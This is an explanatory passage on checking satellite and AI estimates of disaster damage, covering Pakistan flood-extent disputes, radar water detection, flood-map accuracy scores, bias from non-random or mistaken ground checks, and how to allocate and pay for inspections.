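The minister's figure was almost certainly wrong as a measure of flooded land. A third of the area UNOSAT analysed is about 264,000 km², so for the figure to be right, UNOSAT's August map must have missed 189,000 km², or more than 70% of the flood. Satellites do miss water under trees and between buildings, but they are very unlikely to miss this much. Roth and colleagues could assess 205,287 km² in the worst-hit provinces, and 15% of it flooded. For a third of Pakistan to have flooded, about 40% of the remaining land, including mountains and deserts, would have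 had to be under water.

Choosing between 85,000 and 30,492 km² is harder. UNOSAT's estimate of 85,000 km² covered the whole country and included July. It used VIIRS, a sensor with pixels at least 375 metres wide that images most of the country every day but cannot see through cloud. The radar study, which found 30,492 km², used 20-metre pixels but excluded towns and dense vegetation, and its satellite could miss water that came and went between passes.

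UNOSAT may also count normal monsoon water, such as flooded rice fields. Its *Satellite detected water extents from 26 August to 2 September 2024* shows about 37,000 km² of water in just over a week. That is nearly half the August 2022 total, although 2024 had no comparable disaster.

A small random sample would have settled the larger dispute. Of 100 random points in the country, about 33 would have flooded if the minister was right, and nine or ten if UNOSAT was. Local officials could have answered for many of the points by telephone, and points on mountain ridges would have needed no visit because they clearly stayed dry. Telling the UN and radar figures apart would take a larger sample, since 100 points would include about 11 flooded ones if the UN figure was right and four if the radar figure was. With 400 points, the expected numbers are 42 and 15, a difference large enough that sampling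 error would rarely hide it.

The number of people living in or near flooded areas depended on the water's location as well as its area. UNOSAT's estimate of that number rose from at least 22 million for August to at least 33 million for July and August, although the flooded area grew by only 13%.

### How radar finds water

Radar satellites send out microwaves and measure the echo, and they can do this at night and through cloud. Calm water reflects the beam away like a mirror, so it returns a weak echo and looks dark in the image. Most land is rougher and scatters more of the signal back.

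The method that Roth and colleagues used compares each new echo with two expectations. One is the usual echo from water at that viewing angle. The other is the echo from that particular pixel when it is not flooded, at that time of year, calculated from past images. Bayes' rule then gives the chance of a flood. If flooding and no flooding start out equally likely, it is

p(echo if water) / [p(echo if water) + p(echo if land)].

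This example uses invented values in decibels, the usual unit for radar echoes. Water typically returns −18 and a field of crops −10, both with a standard deviation of 2. A reading of −16 is one standard deviation from the water value and three from the crop value. Water is therefore e⁴ ≈ 55 times as likely as crops to produce it, and the chance of a flood is 98%. If the field is instead bare soil that normally returns −15 when dry, the same reading gives a chance of only 41%, so the radar reading can't show whether the field is flooded.

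Dry sand, airport runways, frozen ground and wet snow can all look like water for this reason. Wagner and colleagues report frequent false alarms in some farming regions, because ploughing and early crop growth also weaken the echo. Omissions occur when wind roughens the water or plants stand above it. Plants may have been a common cause of omissions in Pakistan. *Analyzing the Knock-on Impacts of 2022 Floods on Rabi 2023* (2023) estimated that the flood had submerged 26,252 km² by 5 September, about three quarters of it under no more than a metre of water, and cotton and sugar cane can grow taller than that.

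Cities are harder still, because the radar beam reaches the ground at an angle. A building of height h hides a strip of ground h × tan θ wide behind it, where θ is the beam's angle from the vertical. The echo from its front wall obscures another strip, h / tan θ wide, on the side facing the satellite. At 38 degrees, near the middle of Sentinel-1's range, ten-metre buildings on both sides can obscure a street about 20 metres wide if it runs parallel to the satellite's path. Water next to a wall can also strengthen the echo instead of weakening it, because the signal bounces off both surfaces and back to the satellite.

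Copernicus Global Flood Monitoring (GFM), an automatic service that has processed Sentinel-1 images of the world's land since 2021, therefore excludes urban areas. Wagner and colleagues consider this exclusion a safeguard against unreliable maps. The service also excludes forests, deserts and land far above the nearest river, and its full exclusion mask covers 69.9% of the world's land. Much of that land can hardly flood, but it also includes towns where floods can happen.

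If an agency read excluded cells as "not flooded", this safeguard would cause it to miss flooding in the places where most people live. The excluded part of a city needs to be a separate stratum whose total comes only from its own ground checks. Wagner and colleagues see promise in comparing the fine structure of the signal across successive radar images, because it stays stable over buildings until water arrives.

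### Testing flood maps against other maps

Roth and colleagues tested their map around three Pakistani cities against Copernicus emergency maps, which analysts had made by combining automatic classification with their own reading of sharper optical images. The main score was the critical success index (CSI), the number of cells correctly flagged as flooded divided by the sum of correct flags, wrong flags and missed cells. It leaves out cells that both maps show as dry.

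| Area | Commission error rate | Omission error rate | CSI | Mapped flood compared with reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larkana | 5.5% | 15.8% | 80.2% | 11% too small |
| Shikarpur | 2.9% | 31.4% | 67.3% | 29% too small |
| Jacobabad | 17.9% | 13.1% | 73.0% | 6% too large |

Roth and colleagues attribute most of the omissions to the flood's growth in the roughly four hours and 20 minutes between the radar images and the later optical ones. Missed water seems a likelier explanation for much of the difference. Between 18 and 30 August, the flooded area grew by about 800 km² a day, which would add less than 1% in four hours. The water may have spread much faster around Shikarpur, but to explain the difference, it would have had to cover nearly a third of the flood's final area there in a single morning.

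The comparison also left out the built-up land that the radar method excludes, so it tested the maps around cities but not inside them. Roth and colleagues say detecting the general limits of satellite maps would require local inspections or measurements from water-level stations.

The same index is the official measure for GFM, with a target of 70%. In its quality assessment for 2025, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre scored GFM on 12 floods, ten of them from that year. GFM missed the target on two, coastal Ecuador in February 2025 (63.4%) and central Ireland in November (67.0%), and scored between 72.7% and 89.1% on the rest.

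Such scores are hard to compare because they depend on the size of the flood. Landwehr, Dasgupta and Waske (2024), in *Towards robust validation strategies for EO flood maps*, added controlled errors to radar flood maps and measured how different scores changed. Scores that focus on the flooded class were higher for larger floods. The table shows the effect for an invented map that detects 85% of flooded cells and wrongly marks 1% of dry cells as flooded.

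| Share of area flooded | CSI | Overall accuracy | Correlation with the truth | Random checks saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 82% | 96% | 0.88 | 77% |
| 2% | 57% | 99% | 0.73 | 53% |

The method performs equally well in both rows but meets the 70% target in only one. Landwehr and colleagues recommend overall accuracy and the Matthews correlation coefficient, which varied least in well-designed samples. But for the smaller flood, a map that showed no flooding would still have an overall accuracy of 98%. The Matthews coefficient is more useful to an agency because, for yes-or-no maps, it is the correlation in the table, and its square gives the share of checks saved.

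The samples gave the most stable results when stratified. Dasgupta (2022) adds the usual condition that correcting an estimate of flooded area requires a probability sample.

Scores for mapped floods also leave out the floods that were never mapped. Wagner and colleagues looked for 104 known floods in the Sentinel-1 archive and found flood maps for 73. The other 31 were all small or medium-sized, and the satellite either took no image of them or took one that showed no flooded pixels. Delay after the image is taken is less of a problem, since the service typically delivers a map within five hours.

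Some omissions came from a filter meant to reduce false alarms. GFM's developers had removed isolated flooded pixels as noise, which also removed small, scattered floods. They revised the filter in 2025, after the new version raised the CSI by an average of 6.3% in tests by Seewald, Pasik and colleagues (2025).

The map of normal water is another weak point, because the service finds floods by subtracting it from all detected water. A reservoir missing from the map appears as a flood, and a real flood is missed where the map wrongly includes a floodplain. *Evaluating Copernicus Global Flood Monitoring (GFM) Service trade-offs* (Garg, He and colleagues, 2026) identifies the map as a source of both errors. In the 2025 assessment, the normal-water map scored only 31.3% in northern Togo, 38.9% in northern Thailand and 53.1% in eastern India.

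### Pakistan floods again in 2025

*Continuous Flood Nowcasting in South Asia* (2026) describes an automatic system that mapped another major flood three years later. The system combines data from several satellites, and it updated its map every 48 hours during the peak, from 26 August to 2 September 2025. Its developers compared the results with a UNOSAT map, estimates of river flow from the GloFAS forecasting system, and rainfall data. No inspector took part in the comparison, which can show that the timing was plausible but not which fields or homes were under water.

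For June to December, the system found 114,513 km² of flooded land in Pakistan. The paper describes this as nearly seven times the UNOSAT total for the late-August flood, which implies a UN figure of about 16,500 km². But UNOSAT's *Satellite detected water extents from 26 August to 7 September 2025* gives about 39,200 km², which makes the ratio less than three. UNOSAT had not validated this map in the field either.

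The new total is also a third larger than UNOSAT's maximum for 2022, the worse disaster. Part of the reason is probably the longer period, which gives errors more chances to add up. If a map wrongly flags a share q of dry land each time, and the errors are independent, the share flagged at least once in k maps is

1 − (1 − q)ᵏ.

With q at 0.5%, the chance that a place is wrongly flagged at least once is nearly 10% after 20 maps. The system reduced this risk by accepting a flood only when at least three of five votes agreed. That should remove many one-off errors, but not rice fields that stand under water for weeks. Checking whether the water was normal for the season at a random sample of flagged places would show how much of the total was flood.

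### What to collect first

The water's edge disappears sooner than any other evidence, but inspectors can plan to record it because Sentinel-1 passes on a fixed schedule. If teams or drones photograph a random sample of places within an hour or two of a pass, an agency can compare the map with the flood as it was when the satellite imaged it. Each photograph needs a time and a location, along with a measured water depth where that is safe.

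The next task is to check high-water marks before rain or residents wash them away. Inspectors who reach a dry place can record the height of any mark. They can also ask whether water ever reached the place, to test a cumulative map, and whether it was there on the day of the image, to test a single day's map. Interviews are also best done early, while people can still remember which day the water arrived.

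The order of visits matters because land that has dried since the image was taken can look like a mapping error. In Pakistan, the mapped flood area halved about every 16 days after the peak. At that rate, inspectors who started a five-day round of checks five days after the image would find about 20% of the flooded land dry on the first day and 35% by the end. If they worked from north to south, the map would seem to get worse towards the south even if it was equally accurate everywhere. Visiting the sampled places in random order prevents this.

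Where travel makes it impractical to visit sites in random order, checkers should visit the fastest-draining areas first. USAID noted in September 2022 that floodwater in Sindh had largely stayed in place while the national total fell by more than 37%, so checks of standing water there could have waited longer than those elsewhere.

Gauge records can wait once someone has made sure the data are safe, and satellite images can wait because they stay in archives. Insurance claims arrive over weeks or months. Inspectors can assess structural damage to buildings after the water has gone but before major repairs. Checks of the normal-water map should wait until the same month of a year without a flood, when inspectors can see which fields and ponds are normally wet.

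## When checks are not random or the inspectors are wrong

Inspectors may be unable to reach every address on a random list. Suppose rubble cuts off 20,000 of the invented city's 100,000 buildings, including 2,400 of the 5,000 destroyed ones. The AI detects only half of the destroyed buildings in the cut-off area, compared with 69% elsewhere. It wrongly flags 3% of standing buildings in both areas.

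| Zone | Buildings | Destroyed | Missed by the AI | Wrongly flagged | Average AI error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reachable | 80,000 | 2,600 | 800 | 2,322 | +1.9% |
| Cut off | 20,000 | 2,400 | 1,200 | 528 | −3.4% |

Let u be the share of buildings that inspectors cannot reach, and let b₁ and b₂ be the AI's average error in the reachable and cut-off zones. The average error for the whole city is (1 − u)b₁ + u × b₂, but checks in the reachable zone measure only b₁. If the agency subtracts b₁ everywhere, the corrected average is wrong by

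u × (b₂ − b₁).

In this city the result is 0.2 × (−3.4% − 1.9%) ≈ −1.05%, so the agency reports about 3,950 destroyed buildings, 1,050 too few. The raw count was closer, at 850 too high. The number of checks does not appear in the formula, so more checks beside passable roads would make the agency more confident in its estimate without reducing this error.

The bias disappears if the AI's average error is the same in both zones. Equal detection and false-alarm rates are not enough, because a larger share of the cut-off buildings is destroyed. If the AI detected 60% of destroyed buildings everywhere, the corrected total would still be about 750 too low.

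The tuned correction does even worse, with an estimate of about 3,550, because it relies more on the checked buildings, which are unrepresentative here.

### What a convenience check is worth

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, gives an exact formula for the error of an average from any sample, random or not. Let R be 1 for each checked item and 0 for every other item. The average of Y over the checked items equals the average of R × Y over all items, divided by the average of R. Subtracting the true average of Y leaves the covariance of R and Y divided by the average of R. Since R averages n/N, this can be rewritten as

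error = r × √((N − n)/n) × σ,

where N is the number of items, n is the number checked, σ is the standard deviation of the true values and r is the correlation between being checked and the true value. In a simple random sample, r² averages 1/(N − 1), so r is typically about 0.003 in a city of 100,000 buildings.

Suppose the agency instead inspects 5,000 buildings whose owners ask for a visit, and finds 750 of them destroyed. It would estimate 15,000 destroyed buildings in the city, three times the true number, with a 95% confidence interval of about 14,000 to 16,000. The correlation r is only 0.105. To find out how many random checks would have the same typical error, the agency can use

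n / ((N − n) × r²),

which gives 5,000 / (95,000 × 0.0111) ≈ 5. The 5,000 requested inspections are worth about five random ones for estimating the total, although they may be very useful to the owners.

The formula also shows that adding many more checks helps little when inspectors can't reach every building. If they choose at random among the reachable buildings and ignore the AI, 500 checks are about as informative as 129 random checks of the whole city, and 10,000 are about as informative as 154.

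Meng estimated that r was about −0.005 for reporting a vote for Donald Trump in a large 2016 election survey. At that correlation, answers from 2.3 million people, 1% of eligible voters, would be about as accurate as answers from 400 people chosen at random. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026) applies the same calculation to a poll before the 2024 election and finds that bias reduced the effective sample size by over 99% in the biggest states.

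*Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three surveys with official vaccination figures. A survey of Facebook users with about 250,000 responses a week overestimated uptake by 17 percentage points by May 2021, and its April estimate was no more accurate than one from fewer than ten random responses. A smaller panel was recruited by post from a list of addresses and had about 1,000 responses per round. Its intervals contained the official figure in 10 of 11 rounds.

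*Big data, big problems* (2021), a reply that defends the Facebook survey, objects that the formula assumes correct answers. If everyone is vaccinated but half the answers are recorded wrongly, even a perfect random sample gives an estimate of 50%, and the formula attributes the error to selection. Meng also states this assumption. The objection does not make the survey's estimate of vaccine uptake accurate, but it means that a poor score alone cannot show whether the error came from an unrepresentative sample or from incorrect answers.

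The formula also applies to a corrected AI estimate, with the AI's errors in place of the true values. In the city with cut-off buildings, full correction leaves a bias of 1,050, while using the checks from the reachable zone without the AI would leave 1,750. The AI therefore reduces the bias, but the checks cannot show this, because the correlation r cannot be estimated from a sample in which every item was checked.

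### Text messages from Haiti

Four days after the 2010 earthquake, people in Haiti could text their needs to a free number, 4636. Volunteers translated and located the messages, and the mapping platform Ushahidi displayed them. The messages came from people who had a working phone, knew the number and chose to write.

In *How Crowdsourced Data Can Predict Crisis Impact* (2010), Patrick Meier, who worked with Ushahidi, reported early results from a team at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. He wrote that crowdsourced messages could predict the location and extent of damage with "surprisingly high accuracy".

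The full study is Corbane, Lemoine and Kauffmann (2012), *Relationship between the spatial distribution of SMS messages reporting needs*. It compared 1,645 messages with 33,796 heavily damaged or destroyed buildings in a nine-by-nine-kilometre area of Port-au-Prince. The damage data came from the aerial map whose errors the Haitian ground survey later measured. The team counted the messages within a given distance of each damaged building and compared the count with the number expected if the two patterns were unrelated. They found more messages than expected at distances of about 1 to 3.5 kilometres, but no significant link below one kilometre.

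In *Crowdsourced data is not a substitute for real statistics*, Ball, Klingner and Lum (2011) argued that messages and damage were both simply more common where there were more buildings. Lum, a statistician working with the human rights technology group Benetech, rebuilt the dataset as closely as possible, with 1,651 messages and 33,153 damaged buildings. After accounting for building locations, Lum found that the messages did little or nothing to improve predictions of damage, and that their link with damage became weakly negative. Ball and colleagues suggested that people may have left damaged areas before texting, and noted that most messages asked for food, water or medical help.

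The follow-up, *Issues with Crowdsourced Data Part 2* (2011), called the original claim "technically correct" but beside the point. It gave the example of children with bigger feet, who read better because they are older, though nobody would measure shoes to test reading. It also pointed to several badly damaged zones where people had sent few or no messages.

Meier replied in *An Open Letter to the Good People at Benetech* (2011) that a detailed building map may not exist in the first days after a disaster, and that making one for Haiti had been slow and expensive. The study had proposed using messages only to help organize a detailed damage assessment. Meier also said that a more elaborate "Tobit" analysis showed a positive link. Lum answered in the comments that Tobit models are meant for continuous data, and the data here were counts.

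The two sides were partly answering different questions. Suppose a dense neighbourhood has 10,000 buildings, 2,000 of them damaged, and 100 messages come from it. A sparse one has 1,000 buildings, 400 of them damaged, and five messages come from it. The neighbourhood with more messages does have more damaged buildings, but its damage rate is 20%, half that of the sparse one. The message counts could help a rescue coordinator without a building map find where more buildings are damaged. Someone who already has the map gains nothing from the counts and could wrongly conclude that the dense neighbourhood has the higher damage rate.

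Ball and colleagues have the stronger statistical case. Corbane and colleagues themselves found that messages also clustered around undamaged buildings, as building density would produce. The clustering was much stronger around heavily damaged buildings, so there may be some real link between messages and damage. But the 2012 paper leaves the effect of building density and a comparison with a Tobit model for future work. Its predicted damage map resembles the real one, but the team had fitted the model to 1,000 of the damaged buildings in the same area, and the model failed the paper's own test of fit.

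An agency could still use such messages as another estimate and correct it with random checks. The sample would have to include neighbourhoods that sent no messages, since a lack of messages may mean that nobody was hurt or that nobody could send one.

### Places that inspectors cannot reach

One remedy is to reweight the checks. If a city has 50,000 masonry and 50,000 concrete buildings, and inspectors checked 100 masonry and 400 concrete ones, each masonry check can represent 500 buildings and each concrete check 125. Weights that account for more characteristics, such as distance from a road, work as in active sampling, except that a model has to estimate each building's chance of being checked. *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation* (2026) adapts PPI to cases where checked and unchecked items differ in such characteristics.

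Reweighting assumes that, among buildings with the same recorded characteristics, whether a building is checked is unrelated to the AI's error. It also requires every kind of building to have some chance of a check. Song and colleagues describe "doubly robust" versions that remain valid if either the model of which buildings get checked or the model of the true values is right, but even these cannot supply a weight for a zone that nobody could enter. The first assumption can fail even when the weighted sample resembles the population. The US Census Bureau's vaccination survey matched the population on education and race after weighting but still overestimated vaccination by 14 percentage points.

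The agency can also check a random sample of the buildings it can reach and report a total for that zone only. This total requires no assumption about the cut-off buildings because it excludes them. To extend the result to the rest of the city, the agency must assume that the AI makes similar errors there, much as G-DIF relied on a trend learned in one neighbourhood.

A few expensive visits to the cut-off zone can replace that belief with a measurement. The agency can divide each zone into strata of flagged and unflagged buildings, then use a Neyman allocation that accounts for the cost of each visit. If a visit to the cut-off zone costs as much as ten ordinary checks, the usual budget pays for about 184 checks in the reachable zone and 32 in the cut-off one. The resulting estimate of the total is unbiased, with a standard error of about 1,190. Spending the whole budget on 500 reachable buildings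 would give a typical error of about 1,560, mostly from bias that the agency could not detect. The 32 buildings have to be chosen at random within the zone's strata, even if a helicopter can land more easily near others.

If nobody can reach the cut-off zone, the agency can still calculate bounds on the number of destroyed buildings in the city. The zone's 20,000 buildings could all be standing or all be destroyed, so if the reachable zone contains 2,600 destroyed buildings, the city has between 2,600 and 22,600. Further checks in the reachable zone cannot narrow this range, but the agency can narrow it by assuming limits on the destroyed share in the cut-off zone. If engineers are confident that this share is at least the 3.25% found elsewhere and at most 30%, the range becomes 3,250 to 8,600.

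The economist Charles Manski developed such bounds, which work because a share cannot exceed 100%. *Distribution-free predictive inference with instrumental variables* (2026) notes that they do not constrain an average when the values have no upper limit. For repair costs, the agency would first have to set a maximum, such as the price of rebuilding.

### When the inspectors are wrong

Random selection does not correct inspectors' mistakes. Full correction subtracts the average difference between the AI estimates and the inspectors' records, so its average over many draws is the total that inspectors would have recorded if they had visited every building. A better AI makes this figure more precise, but the inspectors' errors remain in it.

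Suppose inspectors record 10% of destroyed buildings as standing and 2% of standing buildings as destroyed. The corrected total then averages

0.90 × 5,000 + 0.02 × 95,000 = 6,400,

which is 1,400 too high.

*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) draws on earlier work that separates the systematic bias of individual labellers from random error. For a quantity such as repair cost, random errors can cancel if inspectors guess too high as often as too low. For a yes-or-no answer, such as whether a building is destroyed, even random mistakes cause bias, because an error about a standing building always raises the count of destroyed buildings and an error about a destroyed one always lowers it.

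This affects the choice between visiting new buildings and revisiting some already checked. If inspectors' errors in estimating repair costs average out to zero, visiting a new building is always better than revisiting one, because it reduces the effect of both inspectors' errors and chance variation between buildings. With yes-or-no answers, repeat visits can reduce bias. The table compares one visit per building with a majority vote from three visits by different inspectors. It uses the error rates above and assumes that inspectors make mistakes independently and that no AI is used.

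| Total visits | Typical error, one visit per building | Typical error, three visits per building |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2,230 | 2,660 |
| 500 | 1,780 | 1,680 |
| 2,000 | 1,500 | 840 |

When the agency can make only a few visits, chance variation matters more than the inspectors' bias, so it should see as many buildings as possible. With many visits, the bias matters more. A majority vote of three inspectors reduces it from 1,400 to about 30, but only because their mistakes are independent. If all three make the same mistake because they follow the same faulty guideline, the vote will not correct it.

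A more reliable approach is to have an expert re-check some of the buildings. Chew and Williams (2026), in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, apply the correction twice. Experts review a random sample of the human-checked items, their answers are used to correct the human labels, and the corrected labels are used to correct the AI. The method works however the human labels are biased, as long as the experts are right and the agency knows each item's chance of an expert review. That chance can differ between items. For example, experts can review most of the items on which two people disagreed, but they also need to review a random sample of the items on which they agreed.

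In the city, inspectors making 500 checks would record about 32 buildings as destroyed and 468 as standing. If an engineer re-checks 100 of the 500 at random, the re-checks remove the bias but add a standard error of about 1,380, nearly as large as the bias. If the engineer instead re-checks all 32 buildings recorded as destroyed and a random 68 of the others, the added standard error is only about 770.

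Chew and Williams tested their method on simulated data and on Wikipedia comments labeled by crowdworkers, treating a reference panel's judgments of the comments as the truth. When the ordinary labels contained useful information, the method's typical error was 10% to 17% lower than the error from using only the expert-reviewed items.

### Several imperfect sources and no reference

Sometimes nobody can supply a trustworthy answer for any item, and two imperfect sources are not enough to work out the true share of buildings destroyed. When two inspectors judge the same buildings, their results give three independent numbers: the shares that both call "destroyed", that only the first does, and that only the second does. But there are five unknowns: the true share destroyed and two error rates for each inspector. With three sources there are seven numbers and seven unknowns, so the equations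 can have a solution.

The solution depends on how often the sources agree. For each source, let d be its sensitivity plus its specificity minus 1, which is 1 for a perfect source and 0 for a guess. If mistakes are independent once the true state is known, the covariance between sources 1 and 2 is

θ(1 − θ) × d₁ × d₂,

where θ is the true share destroyed. Multiplying the covariance of sources 1 and 2 by that of 1 and 3, then dividing by that of 2 and 3, leaves θ(1 − θ) × d₁². A source that agrees with the others more than they agree with each other therefore gets a higher accuracy. How often all three agree provides the last piece needed to separate θ from the error rates. The calculation also has to assume that the sources are better than guessing, or it could swap "destroyed" and "standing".

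Dawid and Skene published a model of this kind in 1979. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (Egami and Shin, 2026) extends the approach to AI labels. It allows error rates to vary with recorded features of each item, such as a text's length or difficulty, and assumes that mistakes are independent once those features are accounted for. This assumption can hold even if three language models all do worse on hard texts, as long as the features capture what makes a text hard.

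The method fails when the AI systems share mistakes that no feature captures. Suppose a satellite image shows 5,000 destroyed buildings, half of which have intact roofs, and three AI systems all treat those the same as standing buildings. If their remaining mistakes are independent, the method reports 2,500 destroyed buildings. The model would still fit the data perfectly, because it correctly estimates how many buildings look destroyed from above.

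Egami and Shin recommend using models from different families and varying their instructions. With more than three sources, they can also test whether the independence assumption fits. In the satellite example, the models would pass this test even though they miss the same buildings. An agency would do better to combine different kinds of evidence, such as a satellite map, residents' phone reports and measurements of roof height, which are less likely to miss the same buildings.

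Egami and Shin also describe a method by Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026) that allows for any amount of overlap in the sources' mistakes. It gives a range instead of a single estimate, and it needs outside limits on the sources' accuracy. The range can be wide. In a simple version with one map, if engineers are sure that the AI detects 50% to 70% of destroyed buildings and wrongly flags 2% to 4% of buildings that were not destroyed, its 5,850 flags are consistent with anything from about 2,800 to 8,000 destroyed buildings.

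### When the AI is usually right

Inspectors often carry a device that shows the AI's estimate. In the invented city, the estimate is right for 95% of buildings, so an inspector who glances at a building from the road and confirms it will rarely be wrong. But the correction depends on the 5% of buildings the AI gets wrong. If inspectors catch only 60% of the AI's mistakes and copy the rest, the corrected total averages 5,850 − 0.6 × 850 = 5,340 instead of 5,000.

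*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) studies how to pay people who check an AI's answers. In a simple case, an inspector who makes effort e (between 0 and 1) catches a share e of the AI's mistakes, and the effort costs the inspector e²/2. If the AI is wrong with probability p and each correct answer earns the inspector a payment w, effort raises the expected payment by w × p × e. The inspector therefore does best by choosing e = w × p.

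To get an effort of 0.8 when p is 4.85%, the agency must pay about 16.5 per correct answer, roughly 50 times what the effort costs the inspector. If a better AI is wrong only 1% of the time, the payment rises to 80.

Yin and colleagues prove that this problem affects every payment rule based only on accuracy, including bonuses for high scores and random spot checks. When pay is proportional to accuracy, the cost of sustaining a given level of effort grows at least as fast as 1/p. More complicated rules may slow the growth, but the cost still grows without limit as the AI approaches perfection.

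The proposed solution is to plant test items. For a small random share of items, the agency already knows the truth and deliberately shows the inspector a wrong AI estimate. An inspector who corrects it earns a bonus. If a share s of the items is planted and the bonus is b, the best effort in the simple case is e = s × b, which no longer depends on how accurate the AI is. Planting 10% of items with a bonus of 8 gives an effort of 0.8 and costs an average of 0.64 per item in bonuses.

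The theorem assumes that inspectors care only about money and effort, know the share of planted items and the bonus, and cannot recognize a planted item without doing the check. Yin and colleagues suggest reusing the AI's past mistakes, which look like the errors inspectors will meet. An agency assessing buildings could use ones that an engineer has already inspected. The agency would have to keep the false estimates out of the map that rescue teams use, and visits to planted buildings would not improve the total.

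The evidence that the scheme works on people is much weaker than the mathematics. Yin and colleagues ran their experiments on the election survey and protein data that Zrnic and Candès had used, and simulated effort with the formula above. For the same precision, their method needed about 80% less money than the alternatives on the survey data and 70% less on the protein data. They paid nobody and observed no inspector's behaviour, so the savings show what would happen if people behaved as the formula assumes.

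Their estimator also requires an accurate estimate of how careful the inspectors are, because it divides each measured AI error by the assumed chance that an inspector catches it. If the agency assumes 80% and the true chance is 60%, it makes only three quarters of the necessary correction.

Hiding the AI's estimate from inspectors would stop them from copying it, but a lazy inspector could still write "standing" everywhere and be correct for 95% of buildings. Planted items are useful even if the bonus changes nobody's behaviour, because they measure how carefully inspectors look. If inspectors correct 40 of 50 planted mistakes, the agency can estimate that they catch 80% of real mistakes, with a standard error of about six percentage points, as long as the planted ones are equally hard to spot.

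## Checking to measure and checking to act

When an agency sends inspectors to planted buildings, it learns how careful they are but helps nobody who has lost a home. Measuring and helping also conflict in ordinary checks. A visit that confirms a destroyed building can lead directly to shelter or money for the people who lived there, but the checks that best measure the total mostly go to unflagged buildings, about 98% of which are standing.

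The table shows what 500 checks achieve in the invented city.

| Checks of flagged buildings | Checks of unflagged buildings | Destroyed buildings found, on average | Standard error of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0 | 256 | no valid estimate |
| 400 | 100 | 207 | 1,365 |
| 300 | 200 | 158 | 975 |
| 200 | 300 | 109 | 811 |
| 89 (Neyman allocation) | 411 | 54 | 738 |
| 29 (random checks, AI ignored) | 471 | 25 | 975 |

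The agency finds about one more destroyed building for every two checks it moves from unflagged buildings to flagged ones. With 300 checks of flagged buildings and 200 of unflagged ones, it finds six times as many destroyed buildings as it would with random checks, and its estimate of the total is just as precise.

Whether it should go that far depends on what the total is for. Suppose the agency orders one shelter for each destroyed building it estimates, and one shelter too many is as bad as one too few. If the estimate's error is roughly normal, the average absolute error is 0.8 times the standard error. On average, the 300/200 split then makes the order wrong by about 189 more shelters than Neyman allocation would, but inspectors find 104 more destroyed buildings. Neyman allocation is better if the harm from each surplus or missing shelter is more than about 55% of the value of finding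 one destroyed building.

*Bayesian Optimal Active Search and Surveying* (Garnett, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2012) defines the two goals formally. The goal of "active search" is to find as many members of a class as possible, and the goal of "active surveying" is to minimize the variance of the estimated number of members. With one check left, a searcher should pick the item most likely to belong to the class, and a surveyor should pick the item whose result will leave the least uncertainty about the total. If buildings are independent and their chances of destruction are known, checking one with chance p removes p(1 − p) from the variance. A searcher would therefore check a building with a 95% chance of destruction before one with a 50% chance, while a surveyor would check the 50% building first because doing so removes about five times as much variance.

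A searcher with more than one check left also gains by using the result of one check to choose the next. Suppose two neighbouring houses are either both destroyed or both standing, with a 30% chance of destruction, and a third house elsewhere has a 40% chance. A crew with two visits that always goes to the house most likely to be destroyed finds 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7 destroyed houses on average. If the crew instead starts with one of the pair, it can go next door if that house is destroyed and to the third house if it is standing. It then finds 2 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.88 on average.

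### Tax audits with two purposes

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) faces the same conflict every year. It audits about 15,000 randomly selected tax returns to estimate how much tax people fail to report, and separately audits suspicious returns to recover money. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) used random audits from 2006 to 2014 to test whether one set of audits could do both jobs. In each simulated year, a program chose 600 returns from more than 10,000 and then received the results of those audits.

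Their mixed design groups returns by predicted underpayment and samples more heavily from groups with higher predictions. Because every return has a known chance of selection, weighting each sampled return by the inverse of that chance gives an unbiased estimate of the total.

| How the program chose returns | Unreported tax found | Bias of the estimated average | Spread of the estimate (standard deviation) | Audits that found less than $200 |
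|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53% |
| Highest predictions only | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% | 37% |
| Highest predictions plus some random audits | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38% |
| Mixed design | $40.5 million | 0.6% | 24.5% | 38% |

The mixed design found 3.2 times as much money as random audits, with 1.7 times the spread. It also led to fewer audits of people who owed nothing. Henderson and colleagues favour it because public agencies often need an estimate that is unbiased by design.

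One could also argue for the third method, which had a typical error of about 10%, combining bias and spread, compared with 15% for random audits and 25% for the mixed design. It reduced the spread by estimating the average from a model trained on all the audits so far. But the researchers could measure its bias only because they already had the results for every return. A tax office using this method would not know whether the bias was 6% or 16%, and a relief agency in the first week has no earlier years of audits to train the model on.

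### What a check is worth

Decision theorists define the value of a check as the expected gain from a better decision, minus the cost of the check. To calculate it, an agency needs to know what it would do without the check and after each possible result.

Suppose the agency can give a household a shelter grant of $2,000, and it judges that the grant prevents $8,000 of harm if the home is destroyed and none otherwise. If p is the chance that the home is destroyed, the grant is worthwhile on average when p × $8,000 is more than $2,000, so the action threshold is 25%.

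A flagged building has a 51.3% chance of being destroyed, so without a check the agency should pay, for an average net benefit of $2,103. With an accurate inspection, it would pay only if the building was destroyed, raising the average benefit to 0.513 × $6,000 ≈ $3,077. The inspection therefore adds $974 on average, or $924 after subtracting its cost if it costs $50.

An unflagged building has a 2.1% chance of being destroyed, so the agency should not pay a grant without checking it first. An inspection would lead to a worthwhile grant in 2.1% of cases, which makes the average gain $127 per inspection, or $77 after the cost of the visit.

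Now suppose the inspector only glances at the building from the road. Inspectors who do this identify 70% of destroyed buildings and wrongly report 10% of standing ones as destroyed.

| Building | Chance of destruction before the glance | If it looks destroyed | If it looks standing | Best decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 51% | 88% | 26% | Pay in either case |
| Unflagged | 2.1% | 13% | 0.7% | Don't pay in either case |

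The glance gives a lot of information, but no result crosses the 25% threshold. It cannot change the decision, so even a cheap glance would waste money for this purpose, though it could still help to estimate the total. If the grant cost $4,000, the threshold would be 50%, and the same glance at a flagged building would improve the decision by about $1,140.

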